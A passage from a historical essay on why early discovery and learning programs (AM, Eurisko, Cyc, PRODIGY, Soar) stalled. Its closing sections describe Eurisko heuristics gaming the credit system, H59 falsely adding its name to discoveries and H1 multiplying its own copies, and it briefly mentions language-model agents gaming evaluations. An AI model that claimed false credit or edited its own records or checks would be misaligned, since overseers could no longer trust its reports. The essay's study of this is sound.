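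Haase's diagnosis of CANONIZE is convincing, but it explains AM's overall decline less well. Many of AM's heuristics could process their own products, and AM went on making well-formed concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even, after most of them were no longer worth making. Haase wrote in 1986 that a program whose outputs fit its inputs will keep running, but that it needs heuristics about its own heuristics to keep succeeding. His diagnosis therefore explained why AM could not continue through CANONIZE, but Lenat's original problem remained for the heuristics that could process their own products.

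### Dietterich's alternative

Dietterich proposed in 1987 that AM was searching a region full of interesting mathematics. If so, Lisp mattered as little as the heuristics did. Trying everything would have taken longer than AM's guided search, but by a polynomial factor rather than an exponential one, which often decides whether a computation is slow or impossible. He argued that any other way of writing the concepts would have worked equally well, because AM "very rarely" used the operators that changed the inside of a definition.

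That last claim contradicts Lenat, who wrote that AM typically altered definitions. A log of which operator produced each of AM's concepts would settle the question, and the recovered source code should make such a log possible.

Dietterich's main evidence was Weimin Shen's brute-force search, which left the internal form of the starting concepts unchanged. Dietterich lists its discoveries as addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squaring, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and iterated exponentiation. This is strong evidence that a program can reach these operations without mutating Lisp. It is weaker evidence about the rest of AM's results, because the list includes no prime numbers or conjectures. Dietterich also did not report how many useless operations Shen's program produced, so nobody can calculate how dense the space was in useful operations.

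The list also suggests that the density came from the choice of operators. Repeating addition gives multiplication, repeating multiplication gives exponentiation, and reversing these operations gives subtraction, division, roots and logarithms. Two operators, one that repeats a function and one that reverses it, would account for most of what Shen's program found. Anyone who chooses such operators has already matched them to arithmetic. Lenat also thought that the density of useful concepts was crucial to AM, and that it depended on the operators and the representation together. So he and Dietterich agreed that AM was searching a rich region, but disagreed about whether Lisp had helped to make it rich.

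Lenat's results in other fields show that such richness can't be expected everywhere. In a simulation of biological evolution, Eurisko detected which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and began to make them together. One offspring had thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears, all in a single generation. According to Lenat, the animals improved quickly when these heuristics guided mutation and hardly at all when mutation was random. He gave no figures, but nobody made a comparison of this kind for AM. In chip design, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat thought that automated discovery would be hopeless at a rate of one in a billion and wouldn't need an AI program at one in five.

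By that standard, elementary mathematics may have been too easy, since well over half of the new concepts AM produced in its productive period were good. This does not prove Dietterich right, because AM's heuristics had already influenced what it tried, and a blind search might have done much worse. Testing this would require running AM's operators without its heuristics and counting the good concepts.

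Dietterich wrote in October 1987 that he was testing his hypothesis by experiment, but he does not appear to have published a result. In his editorial *Exploratory Research in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 1990), he described how a field should progress from exploring a new problem to measuring methods and comparing them under controlled conditions. He mentioned neither AM nor his experiment there, but this is only weak evidence that he had abandoned the experiment, since he took his examples from other kinds of machine learning.

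### What a richer vocabulary would do

These explanations imply different results from giving AM more words for mathematics. If Lenat and Brown are right, new words help to the extent that they make useful ideas shorter to write. For example, a program with ten words has a trillion candidates to search for an idea that takes twelve words to write. Ten more words would reduce that to 8,000 candidates if they let the program write the idea in three words, but if the idea still took twelve, there would be about 4,000 trillion candidates and the search would be thousands of times harder.

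Haase's condition implies that even a well-chosen new vocabulary would have brought AM only a second burst of discoveries, unless the program could use what it built with that vocabulary to produce the next one. If Dietterich is right, the form of the vocabulary would not have mattered. On this view, AM would have succeeded again if the new vocabulary gave it access to another area dense with interesting mathematics, and a brute-force search there would have done nearly as well as one guided by heuristics.

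Later work at NASA gave some indication of how dense such a region is. *Purposive Discovery of Operators* (Sims and Bresina, 1992) sought definitions of mathematical operators in a wider class of representations than Lenat's or Shen's methods could handle, and described the resulting search spaces as immense. The program used a new operator's purpose, meaning what it was supposed to accomplish, to discard unsuitable definitions, although there was too little information to check that purpose completely. This counts against extending Dietterich's hypothesis beyond AM's small starting vocabulary. It also casts doubt on the idea that more expressive power would have been enough to restart AM, because the extra power created a need for better ways to reject candidates.

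Eurisko's record in mathematics suggests something similar, since the new slots it invented there did not lead it to any powerful heuristic about sets or numbers. The vocabulary for heuristics most clearly improved its results, and Lenat had spent years working out what those slots should be.

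## The explanation from missing knowledge, and Cyc as its test

Lenat spent years redesigning Eurisko's slots. Every builder of expert systems faced a similar burden, because a person had to supply what the program knew. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum attributed the failure of AM and Eurisko to missing knowledge, and Lenat spent the rest of his life trying to supply that knowledge through Cyc.

### The bottleneck in expert systems

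Feigenbaum's view of knowledge came from Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives Dendral's figures for a compound with the formula C20H43N. Geometry alone allows 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut that to 14,715,814, rules of thumb for reading mass spectra to 1,284,792, and more basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance then left a single structure. A computer 43 million times as fast could have made up for the missing rules by brute force, but in 1965 it was easier to get the rules from a chemist.

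But asking the chemist was slow. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that in many narrow jobs, 50 to 1,000 if-then rules bring a program to the level of a competent practitioner, and about as many again take it most of the way to expert level. An engineer had to build a first version and let it make mistakes, and most of the rules came from the expert's corrections. The reasoning part of an expert system was simple, so the speed of progress depended on how fast engineers could collect rules, a limit called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

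The finished systems were also brittle. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. A factory-scheduling program could not work out how to use a milling machine after someone drilled a hole through its base plate, while a person would see that the machine could still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought people cope with such surprises by using general knowledge or drawing analogies with distant subjects. An expert system could do neither, because its builders had entered only the knowledge the job normally required.

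### Why a program that knows little learns slowly

Lenat and Feigenbaum then applied the same reasoning to learning, arguing that it is also a hard task and so also depends mainly on knowledge. Without knowledge, a program has trouble telling whether a new generalization will be useful, so it learns slowly, and the little it learns does not speed it up much. They compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They thought the programs probably had enough methods but too few facts to use them on.

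In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat added that most learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows. For example, someone who knows about both medicine and war can ask whether vaccination has a military counterpart. He estimated that Eurisko held roughly ten thousand pieces of knowledge and a six-year-old roughly a billion.

Newborn babies seem to be a counterexample, since they learn a great deal while apparently starting with no knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that evolution has given babies brains suited to learning useful facts and senses that pick out edges, shapes and motion before learning begins.

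The argument fits some of Eurisko's failures well, such as its attempts to rewrite its control loop, but it fits AM's decline in mathematics less well. AM needed knowledge about which properties of numbers were worth studying, and it is not obvious how facts about water or disease would have helped. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed analogy as the link, pointing out that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. But Haase's closure condition leads to the same explosion of combinations, and a program still has to find the few pairs worth considering. Lenat and Feigenbaum had no method for finding them. They proposed to wait until the knowledge base was large, see which searches took too long, and then find out what people know that lets them avoid those searches.

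They made two claims, which the later history of Cyc affects differently. The first was that learning needs a great deal of knowledge to keep going. The second, which they called a hypothesis, was that intelligence requires no sophisticated new control method, because ways of choosing what to do next are just more knowledge. They reported no experiment in which Eurisko kept improving for longer after receiving more everyday knowledge.

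### Three curves and a forecast

Lenat and Feigenbaum graphed how fast a program can gain knowledge against how much it already has. The curve for hand coding is roughly flat. It might slope down, because related entries become harder to find, or up, because people can copy and edit a similar entry. Learning from language, through reading and conversation, becomes faster than hand coding once the program knows enough to understand what it reads. Both curves drop to zero at the frontier of human knowledge, where nobody can supply the next fact. Discovery is very slow at first but keeps accelerating, and it is the only way to go beyond the frontier. Lenat and Feigenbaum put AM and Eurisko at the far left of the graph, where the discovery curve is almost level.

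The graph implied a three-stage plan. People would enter a large body of knowledge by hand, the program would add to it by reading, and finally it would run its own experiments.

The handover from people to program depends on how fast people add facts and how fast the program learns from those it has. Suppose a team adds *h* facts a year by hand, and each year the program can learn new facts equal to a fraction *c* of those it already has. Learning overtakes hand entry when the program has *h*/*c* facts. For a team adding 750,000 a year, that happens at 7.5 million facts if *c* is 10 per cent, and at 75 million if *c* is 1 per cent. Nobody had measured *c*. If a person must check every fact the program learns, the number of checkers limits the rate of learning, however much the program knows.

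For the hand-coding stage, Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast under a million frames, about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and about a decade. Three estimates of how much people know supported the size:

- The Cyc team expected 30 frames for each of 30,000 encyclopedia articles, or 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project had 200,000 words, with one frame per word for each of a few languages.
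- Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, assumed four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which comes to about 800,000 over 200,000 hours.

They thought 20 to 50 per cent of this knowledge would be enough. They called the evidence that hard tasks need knowledge overwhelming, and the evidence that breadth matters strong. They described the evidence for the three stages as moderate, and the evidence that anyone could complete them before 2000 as only suggestive.

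Two years later Lenat gave a version that was easier to check. Cyc had about half a million entries, and he expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he expected, it would be cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He jokingly answered the question in his title with "September 1, 1994."

### Cyc's record

The Cyc team at MCC, an industry research consortium in Austin, Texas, went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, entering mainly what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. From a sentence about people burning coke to turn ore into metal, they might record that coke and ore must each be worth less than metal, and then generalize this to other commercial processes.

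At first, Cyc seemed to get easier to extend as it grew. Lenat reported in 1989 that each new fact took less effort to enter because more of the basic concepts it needed were already in the system. Cyc also helped by generating guesses for new entries, detecting subtle conflicts and finding gaps. In this small way, existing knowledge sped up the acquisition of more, though people still decided what to add.

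Around 1990 the team replaced Cyc's frames with a more expressive logical language and re-entered much of the knowledge. By 1995, when the project moved to a private company, Cycorp, Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million assertions in the new language. In 2001, seven years after the expected handover, Lenat hoped that internet volunteers would add 10 million assertions over the next year. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* gives the totals after four decades.

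| | Forecast in 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under a million frames | About 30 million assertions |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | About $200 million |
| Time | About ten years | About forty years |
| Next stage | Learning mainly by reading | No takeover by autonomous learning |

The sizes are in different units, because one frame holds several assertions. In 1995 Cyc had about ten assertions per concept, so a million frames would be roughly 10 million assertions. Cyc ended with three times that, but did not reach the 50 million entries forecast in 1989. The pace of hand coding changed little. The team spent about 100 person-years entering the first million assertions in the new language, or about 10,000 per person-year, and the average over the whole project was about 15,000. This comparison is also rough, because the later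 person-years included programming and work for customers.

The forecast's larger error was about reading. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that researchers had, in a sense, already solved the problem of language understanding, and that programs lacked knowledge of the world. In 1994 the Cyc team reported that Cyc could parse about 75 per cent of the sentences in news stories from a typical issue of *USA Today*, and could turn most of those into logic if it knew all the names. But in 2006 Cycorp researchers reported on a system that turned English into logic and used Cyc to check the results. Human reviewers judged only about half of the sentences it produced correct. With that error rate, someone had to check everything. In a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Lenat still described people checking each assertion by hand before it went into Cyc.

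Liu suspects that much of what sentences convey does not fit into a logical language at all, and that better translation software would therefore not be enough. If so, adding more logic would not have got Cyc to the reading stage.

Cyc had practical uses. By 2016, Lenat was describing it as essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was bringing it to market. The Cleveland Clinic had been using Cyc to help find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to return suitable patients with a chain of reasoning for each. Lenat said in 2019 that this project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about half a per cent of Cyc's total, and that 95 per cent of the assertions used to answer the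 clinic's questions were already there. If his figures are right, they are good evidence that broad knowledge carries over to new subjects, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted. But people had to write the new assertions, so the figures are not evidence that Cyc could learn.

Cycorp also supported itself for decades, but Liu found that its known commercial products used standard methods from expert systems and data integration. Liu saw no sign that common sense gave them an advantage over competitors.

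### Smith's objection

Brian Cantwell Smith, who had designed 3-Lisp, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). *Foundations of artificial intelligence* (Kirsh 1991), an introduction to the same journal volume, describes the core of Smith's objection. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted to write down how concepts relate to one another, and to treat explaining how symbols come to refer to things in the world as a separate job. But if having a concept requires a large background of skill in perceiving, acting and reasoning, explaining how symbols refer may be most of the work.

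Kirsh gives an example of what a written rule can leave out. The rule is that moving a block also moves any block it supports. It can fail when the upper block rests on several lower ones and someone removes just one of them. People know from experience which cases the rule is for, but the rule doesn't specify them. Cyc's builders had a similar problem when Cyc inferred that a melted bronze statue was still a statue. They had entered that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but had not thought to add that a statue must keep its shape.

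In 1989 Lenat described the alternative of building a machine with a body and a baby's instincts, and letting it play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. He chose instead to enter the knowledge directly, with only as much detail about perception and movement as Cyc would need to reason about people perceiving and moving.

Kirsh accepted that the body affects what a creature needs to know, but he thought only experiments could show how often this matters. It matters a great deal for grasping an object but very little for solving number problems. Smith's objection therefore explains Cyc's difficulties better than it explains AM's. AM's concepts were also more closely tied to use than most of Cyc's, since AM could run their definitions.

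### McDermott's objection

In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked the "logicist" programme of first writing down what people know as logical formulas and working out later how a program should use them. Reichgelt (1987) lists him among those who had adopted this programme. He did not dispute that programs need a lot of knowledge, and wrote that almost everyone in AI would accept this (quoted in Hewitt, 1986, *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*). He objected to the further assumption that most reasoning is deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A doctor who settles on the most likely diagnosis is not reasoning deductively, because the evidence could also fit another disease.

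Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed and gave a reason that also applies to discovery programs. Most conclusions that follow from a set of beliefs are not worth drawing, and which ones are depends on what the reasoner wants and expects to gain, not on its beliefs alone. One agent could therefore be intelligent and another stupid even if their beliefs were identical. Doyle still saw a point in writing knowledge down, but he wanted researchers to formalize preferences and plans as well as facts, which Eurisko's Worth numbers had done crudely.

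Unlike typical logicists, Lenat and Feigenbaum mocked attempts to axiomatize the world and expected much of learning to happen by analogy. But Cyc came to depend heavily on deduction, and its general-purpose deduction method was too slow for so much knowledge. The team wrote faster methods for particular kinds of question, about two dozen by 1989 and eventually more than a thousand, and switched the general method off in 2010. This supports McDermott's point, because much of Cyc's ability lay in procedures for using facts, and people had to write those procedures as well as the facts.

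Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at MIT, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. Hewitt argued that real bodies of knowledge contradict themselves. One theory may imply that a nuclear plant is safe on a certain date and another that it is not, and deduction cannot choose between them. Cyc partly addressed this problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum required only local consistency, and Cyc's builders divided its assertions among thousands of contexts that could contradict one another. That kept contradictions from spreading, but a program that learned by reading would still have to decide which source to believe.

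### What Cyc's failure refutes

In 2015, when Cyc had about 15 million assertions, Lenat said it had 95 per cent of the knowledge it needed to start learning on its own. It then doubled in size without doing so. Cyc's defenders can say that it was still too small, since it fell short of the 50 million entries Lenat had planned for and far short of the billion things he thought a child knew. But unless someone measures how much faster Cyc learned as it grew, they could give the same excuse at any size.

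Another defence is that Cyc was too closed for outsiders to build on. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that restricted access held back an open-source community, and that the public version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of Cyc. This restricted access helps explain why few other researchers used Cyc. It explains less well why Cyc failed to learn by reading, since Cycorp's own staff had access to everything.

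Lenat himself set the standard of self-sustaining learning for Cyc, though it may have been the wrong one. A system that answers doctors' questions and shows its reasoning can be useful without improving itself. But Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic AI, noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, so there was little evidence that it succeeded by any other standard either.

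Cyc's record refutes the forecast and is strong evidence against hand-written logic as a practical way to reach self-sustaining learning. Cyc passed the size planned in 1987 and learning did not take over, which also weakens the hypothesis that enough knowledge would make new methods of control unnecessary. The record does not refute the claim that learning requires a great deal of knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that AI needs extensive built-in knowledge of the world, and treats how to encode and use it as a separate question. Language models have since acquired such knowledge through pretraining on text, without anyone entering it as assertions. Chaudhri and colleagues observe that most of that knowledge is implicit. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted knowledge to be explicit so that other rules could check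 and correct it, as in a reflective system.

No one yet knows whether more knowledge would have kept Eurisko going. The direct test would be to run its heuristics on a knowledge base the size of Cyc's, but there appears to be no published report of anyone doing so.

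## The explanation from the running cost of learned rules

Knowledge takes time to use, because a program must search what it knows whenever it makes a decision. The time required made Cyc's general deduction method impractical. In the 1980s, programs that learned their own rules had similar trouble with far less knowledge. The new rules were correct, but some programs became slower as they learned. This happens when finding and matching learned rules takes more time than the rules save, which researchers call the utility problem.

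### From a solved problem to a stored rule

PRODIGY planned by comparing its goal with the current situation and looking for actions that would reduce the difference. It had to decide which branch of the search to continue, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to apply it to. Without guidance, it tried the options in turn and backed up when one failed. A control rule made it select, reject or prefer an option.

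PRODIGY learned such rules by explanation-based learning, proving why something happened in one case and keeping only the facts that the proof needed. Suppose it must build a tower with block A on B and B on C. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before moving B, because it can lift only a block with nothing on top. PRODIGY could prove why that order forced it to undo a step, using descriptions of its actions and its own planning method. The proof would be the same for any three blocks, so variables can replace the names. The resulting rule is to work on getting *y* onto *z* first when the goals are to have *x* on *y* and *y* on *z*.

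PRODIGY could not know in advance when this rule would apply. Each time it chose between goals, it had to compare the rule's conditions with the current situation, and it paid for the comparison even when the rule turned out to be irrelevant. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required a rule's cumulative benefits to outweigh the cumulative cost of testing whether it applied. Steven Minton, who built PRODIGY's learning component, expressed this as a measure:

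utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost.

A rule that takes 5 milliseconds (ms) to check and saves 200 ms on 2 per cent of occasions has a utility of 200 × 0.02 − 5 = −1 ms. The program loses an average of 1 ms each time it considers the rule, even though the rule's advice is always right. If a simpler version of the conditions takes only 3 ms to check, the rule saves an average of 1 ms.

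### Minton's experiments

Most earlier explanation-based learners did not check whether the rules they learned were worth keeping. *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988; revised 1990) describes how PRODIGY did. PRODIGY first simplified each new rule, because the proofs tended to produce long-winded conditions. Then, as it solved more problems, it measured the time spent matching the rule. It estimated how much search time the rule would have saved in the example it came from, and credited that amount each time the rule applied. PRODIGY deleted any rule whose total matching time exceeded its total saving, leaving only about 20 per cent of the rules.

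Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred randomly generated problems about stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling a machine shop. PRODIGY learned from training problems, went through a settling period in which it only discarded rules, and then attempted test problems of increasing difficulty. The surviving rules made it two to three times as fast, nearly as good a result as hand-written rules gave, according to *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book of the same name. Minton also found that simplifying the rules and filtering them by utility, which removed most of them, were both critical to the benefit of learning.

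Zito-Wolf had expected a larger effect. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and a rule that always eliminates one option at each step leaves 1,024, so the advantage should grow rapidly with the length of the problem. This growth appeared in some of Minton's individual examples but not clearly in his overall results. A constant twofold or threefold speed-up helps much less. If each extra step triples the search, it lets the planner look at most one step further ahead in the same time.

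### When a few rules slow the whole program

Soar learned a new rule whenever its existing rules did not determine what to do next. It set up a subgoal to work out an answer, then traced the answer back through the rules that had produced it to the facts they had started from. Those facts became the conditions of the new rule, called a chunk, and the answer became its action. Chunking added rules but never deleted or revised any.

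In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured eight tasks before and after chunking. An action here is the smallest step a Soar rule takes.

| Task | Chunks learned | Actions fell by a factor of | Time per action rose by a factor of | Overall speed-up in matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 |
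| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.99 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 |

Chunking reduced the number of actions in every task, so counting only actions would miss any slowdown, which appears as a speed-up below 1. On the magic square, five chunks quadrupled the total matching time.

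The trouble came from individual chunks that took a great deal of computation to match, not from the number of chunks. Soar's matcher looked for every way to satisfy a rule's conditions. Suppose a chunk applies when a ten-step route leads from the current position to some other point, and four roads leave every point. The matcher may have to follow 4¹⁰ routes, more than a million. Control rules might have guided the original problem solving almost straight to the goal, but the chunk did not include that guidance.

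Soar also could not fix this problem by reasoning about it. It could reflect on an impasse and use all its knowledge to resolve it, but it could not inspect its stored rules, and nothing it learned could stop or redirect the matcher. A programmer who wrote a rule that was slow to match could at least notice and rewrite it.

Tambe and his colleagues found expensive chunks in only these four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history. The way a person had set up the task also mattered. When each tile in the eight-puzzle carried a label for whether it was in its final place, the average chunk needed 22 conditions instead of 34, and time per action rose fourfold instead of nearly sevenfold. Testing the conditions in the best order reduced the work of matching expensive chunks by a factor of two to three, but finding that order could take an hour for a single rule.

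### The remedies and what they cost

Tambe and colleagues preferred to make it impossible to learn chunks that were slow to match. Most of the branching in the matcher came from attributes with several values, such as a state that lists three blocks. If an attribute can have only one value, the matcher has only one way to proceed, and its work grows in proportion to the number of conditions. This restriction made the language less expressive. A programmer might have to store the three blocks as a chain, each pointing to the next, and a rule learned about the second block might then not apply to the third. Lenat had made Eurisko more productive by enriching its vocabulary, so the restriction removed something a discovery program needs.

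A less drastic aim was to ensure that using a learned rule never takes more computation than solving the original problem did. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* points out that the usual ways of producing rules that need less computation could not guarantee this. One way to get closer is for the rule to include the control knowledge that guided the original search, but the rule then covers fewer situations.

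Robert Doorenbos, at Carnegie Mellon, studied how the number of rules affects matching speed. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* examined several large learning systems, one of which had learned 113,938 rules. The standard matchers slowed down on these systems, partly because each change in the current situation affected more rules as the total grew. Doorenbos's improved matcher temporarily disconnected parts of rules that could not succeed because some other condition had no match. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* reported that five of seven test systems learned more than 100,000 rules each without a significant increase in matching time. This is the best evidence that a growing rule base need not slow a program down, but the method gives no general protection against a single rule whose own conditions take exponential time to match.

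Deciding which rules to keep was a separate problem, and Minton's filter was less reliable than his results suggested. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, objected that the filter estimated each saving from one example and treated rules as if they did not interact. Suppose two rules each eliminate the same 200 ms of search on 4 per cent of occasions, and each takes 5 ms to check. Either rule alone saves 3 ms on average, but using both adds 2 ms, because the second rule adds checking time without eliminating any more search. Such errors could lead PRODIGY to learn a set of rules that made it up to ten times slower than before learning.

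Their own program, COMPOSER, tested new rules before adopting them. It recorded where each rule would have applied, without using it, then calculated how much search time the rule would have saved and subtracted the time spent checking whether it applied. It adopted a rule only when the average gain was positive at a chosen level of confidence, 90 per cent in their experiments. It then discarded its statistics on the remaining candidates, because the new rule had changed the planner.

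Gratch and DeJong trained COMPOSER and its rivals on 100 problems in each of three domains, tested them on 100 more, and repeated this eight times. COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in two domains. In the third, it adopted no rules, apparently because none helped. In that same domain, PRODIGY's own filter kept a rule that took a great deal of computation to use, which made the planner slower than it was without learning.

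This caution required many trials. Suppose each problem offers one occasion to use the rule that saves 200 ms on 2 per cent of occasions and takes 3 ms to check. Its average gain is 1 ms per problem, with a standard deviation of 28 ms. Over 50 problems, there is a 36 per cent chance that the rule never applies and seems only to waste time. Distinguishing the gain from chance at 90 per cent confidence takes about (1.645 × 28)², or 2,100, problems. A rival method with stricter guarantees adopted nothing within the 100 training problems.

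COMPOSER also had difficulty evaluating rules that told the planner to prefer one option over another. It could calculate what a rule would save by cutting off part of a search that had already taken place. But a preference might lead the planner to options it had not yet explored, and COMPOSER could measure the effect of that only by running the search again.

Learned rules can also reduce the quality of solutions. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, describe how a program that gets an answer from a learned rule may miss a better one that its original problem solving would have found. A faster matcher doesn't fix this problem, which may be more serious than slow matching for a program meant to make discoveries.

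### What running cost explains

The time needed to check learned rules explains well why gains shrink or reverse as rules accumulate. Suppose each rule saves 200 ms when it applies and takes 5 ms to check on every occasion, that no two rules save the same work, and that the first applies on 20 per cent of occasions, the second on 10 per cent, the third on 6.7 per cent and so on. The eighth rule saves only as much time as it takes to check, and every later rule slows the program down. A program that keeps them all is slower with 33 rules than with none. If checking becomes ten times faster, rules stop saving time at the eightieth instead of the eighth, but the greatest total gain only rises from about 69 to 159 ms. Faster checking delays the point at which new rules stop helping, but it does not supply more rules that save much time. Language-model agents with growing memories and tool libraries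 face a version of the same trade-off.

AM's decline fits this explanation poorly, since AM ran out of promising tasks, not processor time. Eurisko is a less clear case. Its ratings and repairs of heuristics took running time into account, but Lenat does not appear to have reported how much processor time it spent matching rules. The faults he described most often were bad changes, not slow ones.

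Each of PRODIGY's control rules also followed from the descriptions of the domain and the planner that people had given it, so none was a new idea in the sense that AM's concept of a prime number was. Zito-Wolf noted that this kind of learning cannot add anything that existing knowledge doesn't already imply, such as a generalization from observed cases. A program called STATIC derived control rules by analysing the description of a domain, without solving any training problems. Etzioni's *STATIC* (1991) reports that in Minton's own domains the program acquired its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY and sped up the planner by up to three times as much. In these domains, at least, solving training problems had added nothing that analysis could not provide.

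Greater speed can still let a system solve more problems when time is limited. In *Adaptive Problem-Solving for Large-Scale Scheduling Problems*, Gratch and Chien applied COMPOSER to a scheduler for NASA's deep-space antennas. The average strategy it learned performed 50 per cent better than one designed by an expert, the best performed 70 per cent better, and the scheduler could solve more problems within its time limit. But people had supplied the range of strategies to choose from, the measure of success and a large set of representative problems. COMPOSER improved its strategy step by step within that range and could get stuck at one that no single change would improve.

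Open-ended improvement would have required each gain to help produce the next, but PRODIGY's gains tended to make further learning harder. A faster planner can attempt harder problems, but PRODIGY learned its best rules from simple ones, which is why Minton had ordered the training problems by difficulty. Long, complicated solutions produced rules so specific that they seldom applied. In *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, Etzioni and Minton traced this fault to the method itself, which finds the conditions under which one particular proof works and therefore often keeps irrelevant details of the example. With a perfect matcher, keeping these rules would have added little computation, but they would still have been nearly useless for finding better ones.

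## The explanation from unreliable evaluation

PRODIGY and COMPOSER learned rules only to make a planner faster, so timing the planner could show whether a rule helped. Eurisko's rules had many purposes, and in several of its fields nothing outside the program measured whether a new concept or heuristic was any good. Eurisko had to rate these itself, and its ratings were sometimes very wrong. A program that cannot distinguish its good changes from its bad ones may get worse as it makes more changes.

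### How Eurisko rated its own work

Eurisko rated units from 0 to 1000, based heavily on their history inside the program. According to Lenat, a unit's usefulness to Eurisko depended on how compact it was, how little processor time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies Eurisko had built with it, and how many changes to it had been fruitful. But Eurisko itself also assessed which analogies were interesting and which changes were fruitful.

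Each unit in Eurisko had a slot for its creator. Johnson reports that these slots all held Lenat's name when the Traveller experiments began, and that more and more of them came to hold the names of heuristics. When a unit did well, the heuristics that had made it gained Worth, and Eurisko then tended to choose them more often.

In mathematics, rules about what makes a concept interesting took the place of an external goal. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a rule that raises interest in a collection if exactly one of its members has some interesting property. Each number has exactly one factorization made up entirely of primes, so the rule raised interest in factorization, a central topic in arithmetic. But it also did so because each number has exactly one factorization that includes 1, the number itself times 1, and it could not distinguish this trivial pattern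 from the important one.

The ratings seem to have worked fairly well for mathematical concepts, since people agreed with Eurisko about the 200 it judged interesting. Lenat does not report anyone checking the 800 or so that it passed over, so nobody knows how many good concepts Eurisko rejected. Heuristics were harder to rate, because the rating depended on the value of everything a heuristic had produced and on accurate records of what it had produced.

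### A heuristic that filled the agenda with its own copies

Lenat (1981) saved a log of a Eurisko run on 20 March 1981 that shows the credit system at work. One of the heuristics, H1, was the rule that the program should consider narrower versions of anything that is only occasionally useful. Lenat had expected this rule to produce sensible narrower versions of itself, such as one that waits for three successes. In the log, Eurisko applied H1 to H1 itself, but it made each new version by picking one slot at random and altering its contents. One version differed only in its short description, which was now the single word "Specialize". Another had a different number in its printing instructions, and several just had a lower Worth.

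Eurisko made 42 copies of H1, most of which kept its high rating. It therefore gave the task of finding uses for each of these a priority of about 700, although none had yet achieved anything. H1's own Worth rose from 705 to 713 during the run. Eurisko then applied the copies to another heuristic, H5, working on 28 tasks in a row that proposed narrower versions of it. Nearly every task credited a different copy of H1.

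Some of the random edits also changed where credit went. The copy H1-11 had the name of another copy, H1-2, where its own should have been. H1-11 later appears to have proposed a task, but H1-2 got the credit in the log.

Eurisko had a heuristic for dealing with such clutter, labelled "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". It looked for rules whose products had never been used and deleted such a rule if its Worth had fallen to 175 or below. But it skipped any rule with even one product that Eurisko had used, however trivially, so a rule that made working copies of itself could easily avoid deletion.

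Lenat was still debugging the program and interrupted this run several times, so the finished Eurisko may have behaved better. But the log shows that a rule could gain influence without finding anything, even when no rule was altering the records in its own favor.

### H59 and the protected core

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, did alter the records. Its Worth quickly rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see what made the rule so valuable, so he monitored it closely. He found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

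H59 had found nothing, but Eurisko's records listed it as a contributor to one success after another. A high Worth also made Eurisko more likely to run the rule, which gave it more chances to add its name. Eurisko kept whatever scored well, and a rule could score well more easily by taking credit for discoveries than by making them. This happened without any part of the program trying to cheat. Some language-model agents have since gamed their evaluations too.

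Lenat found this kind of fault particularly hard to prevent. He could have added a check on the list of discoverers, but the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed the check as well. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

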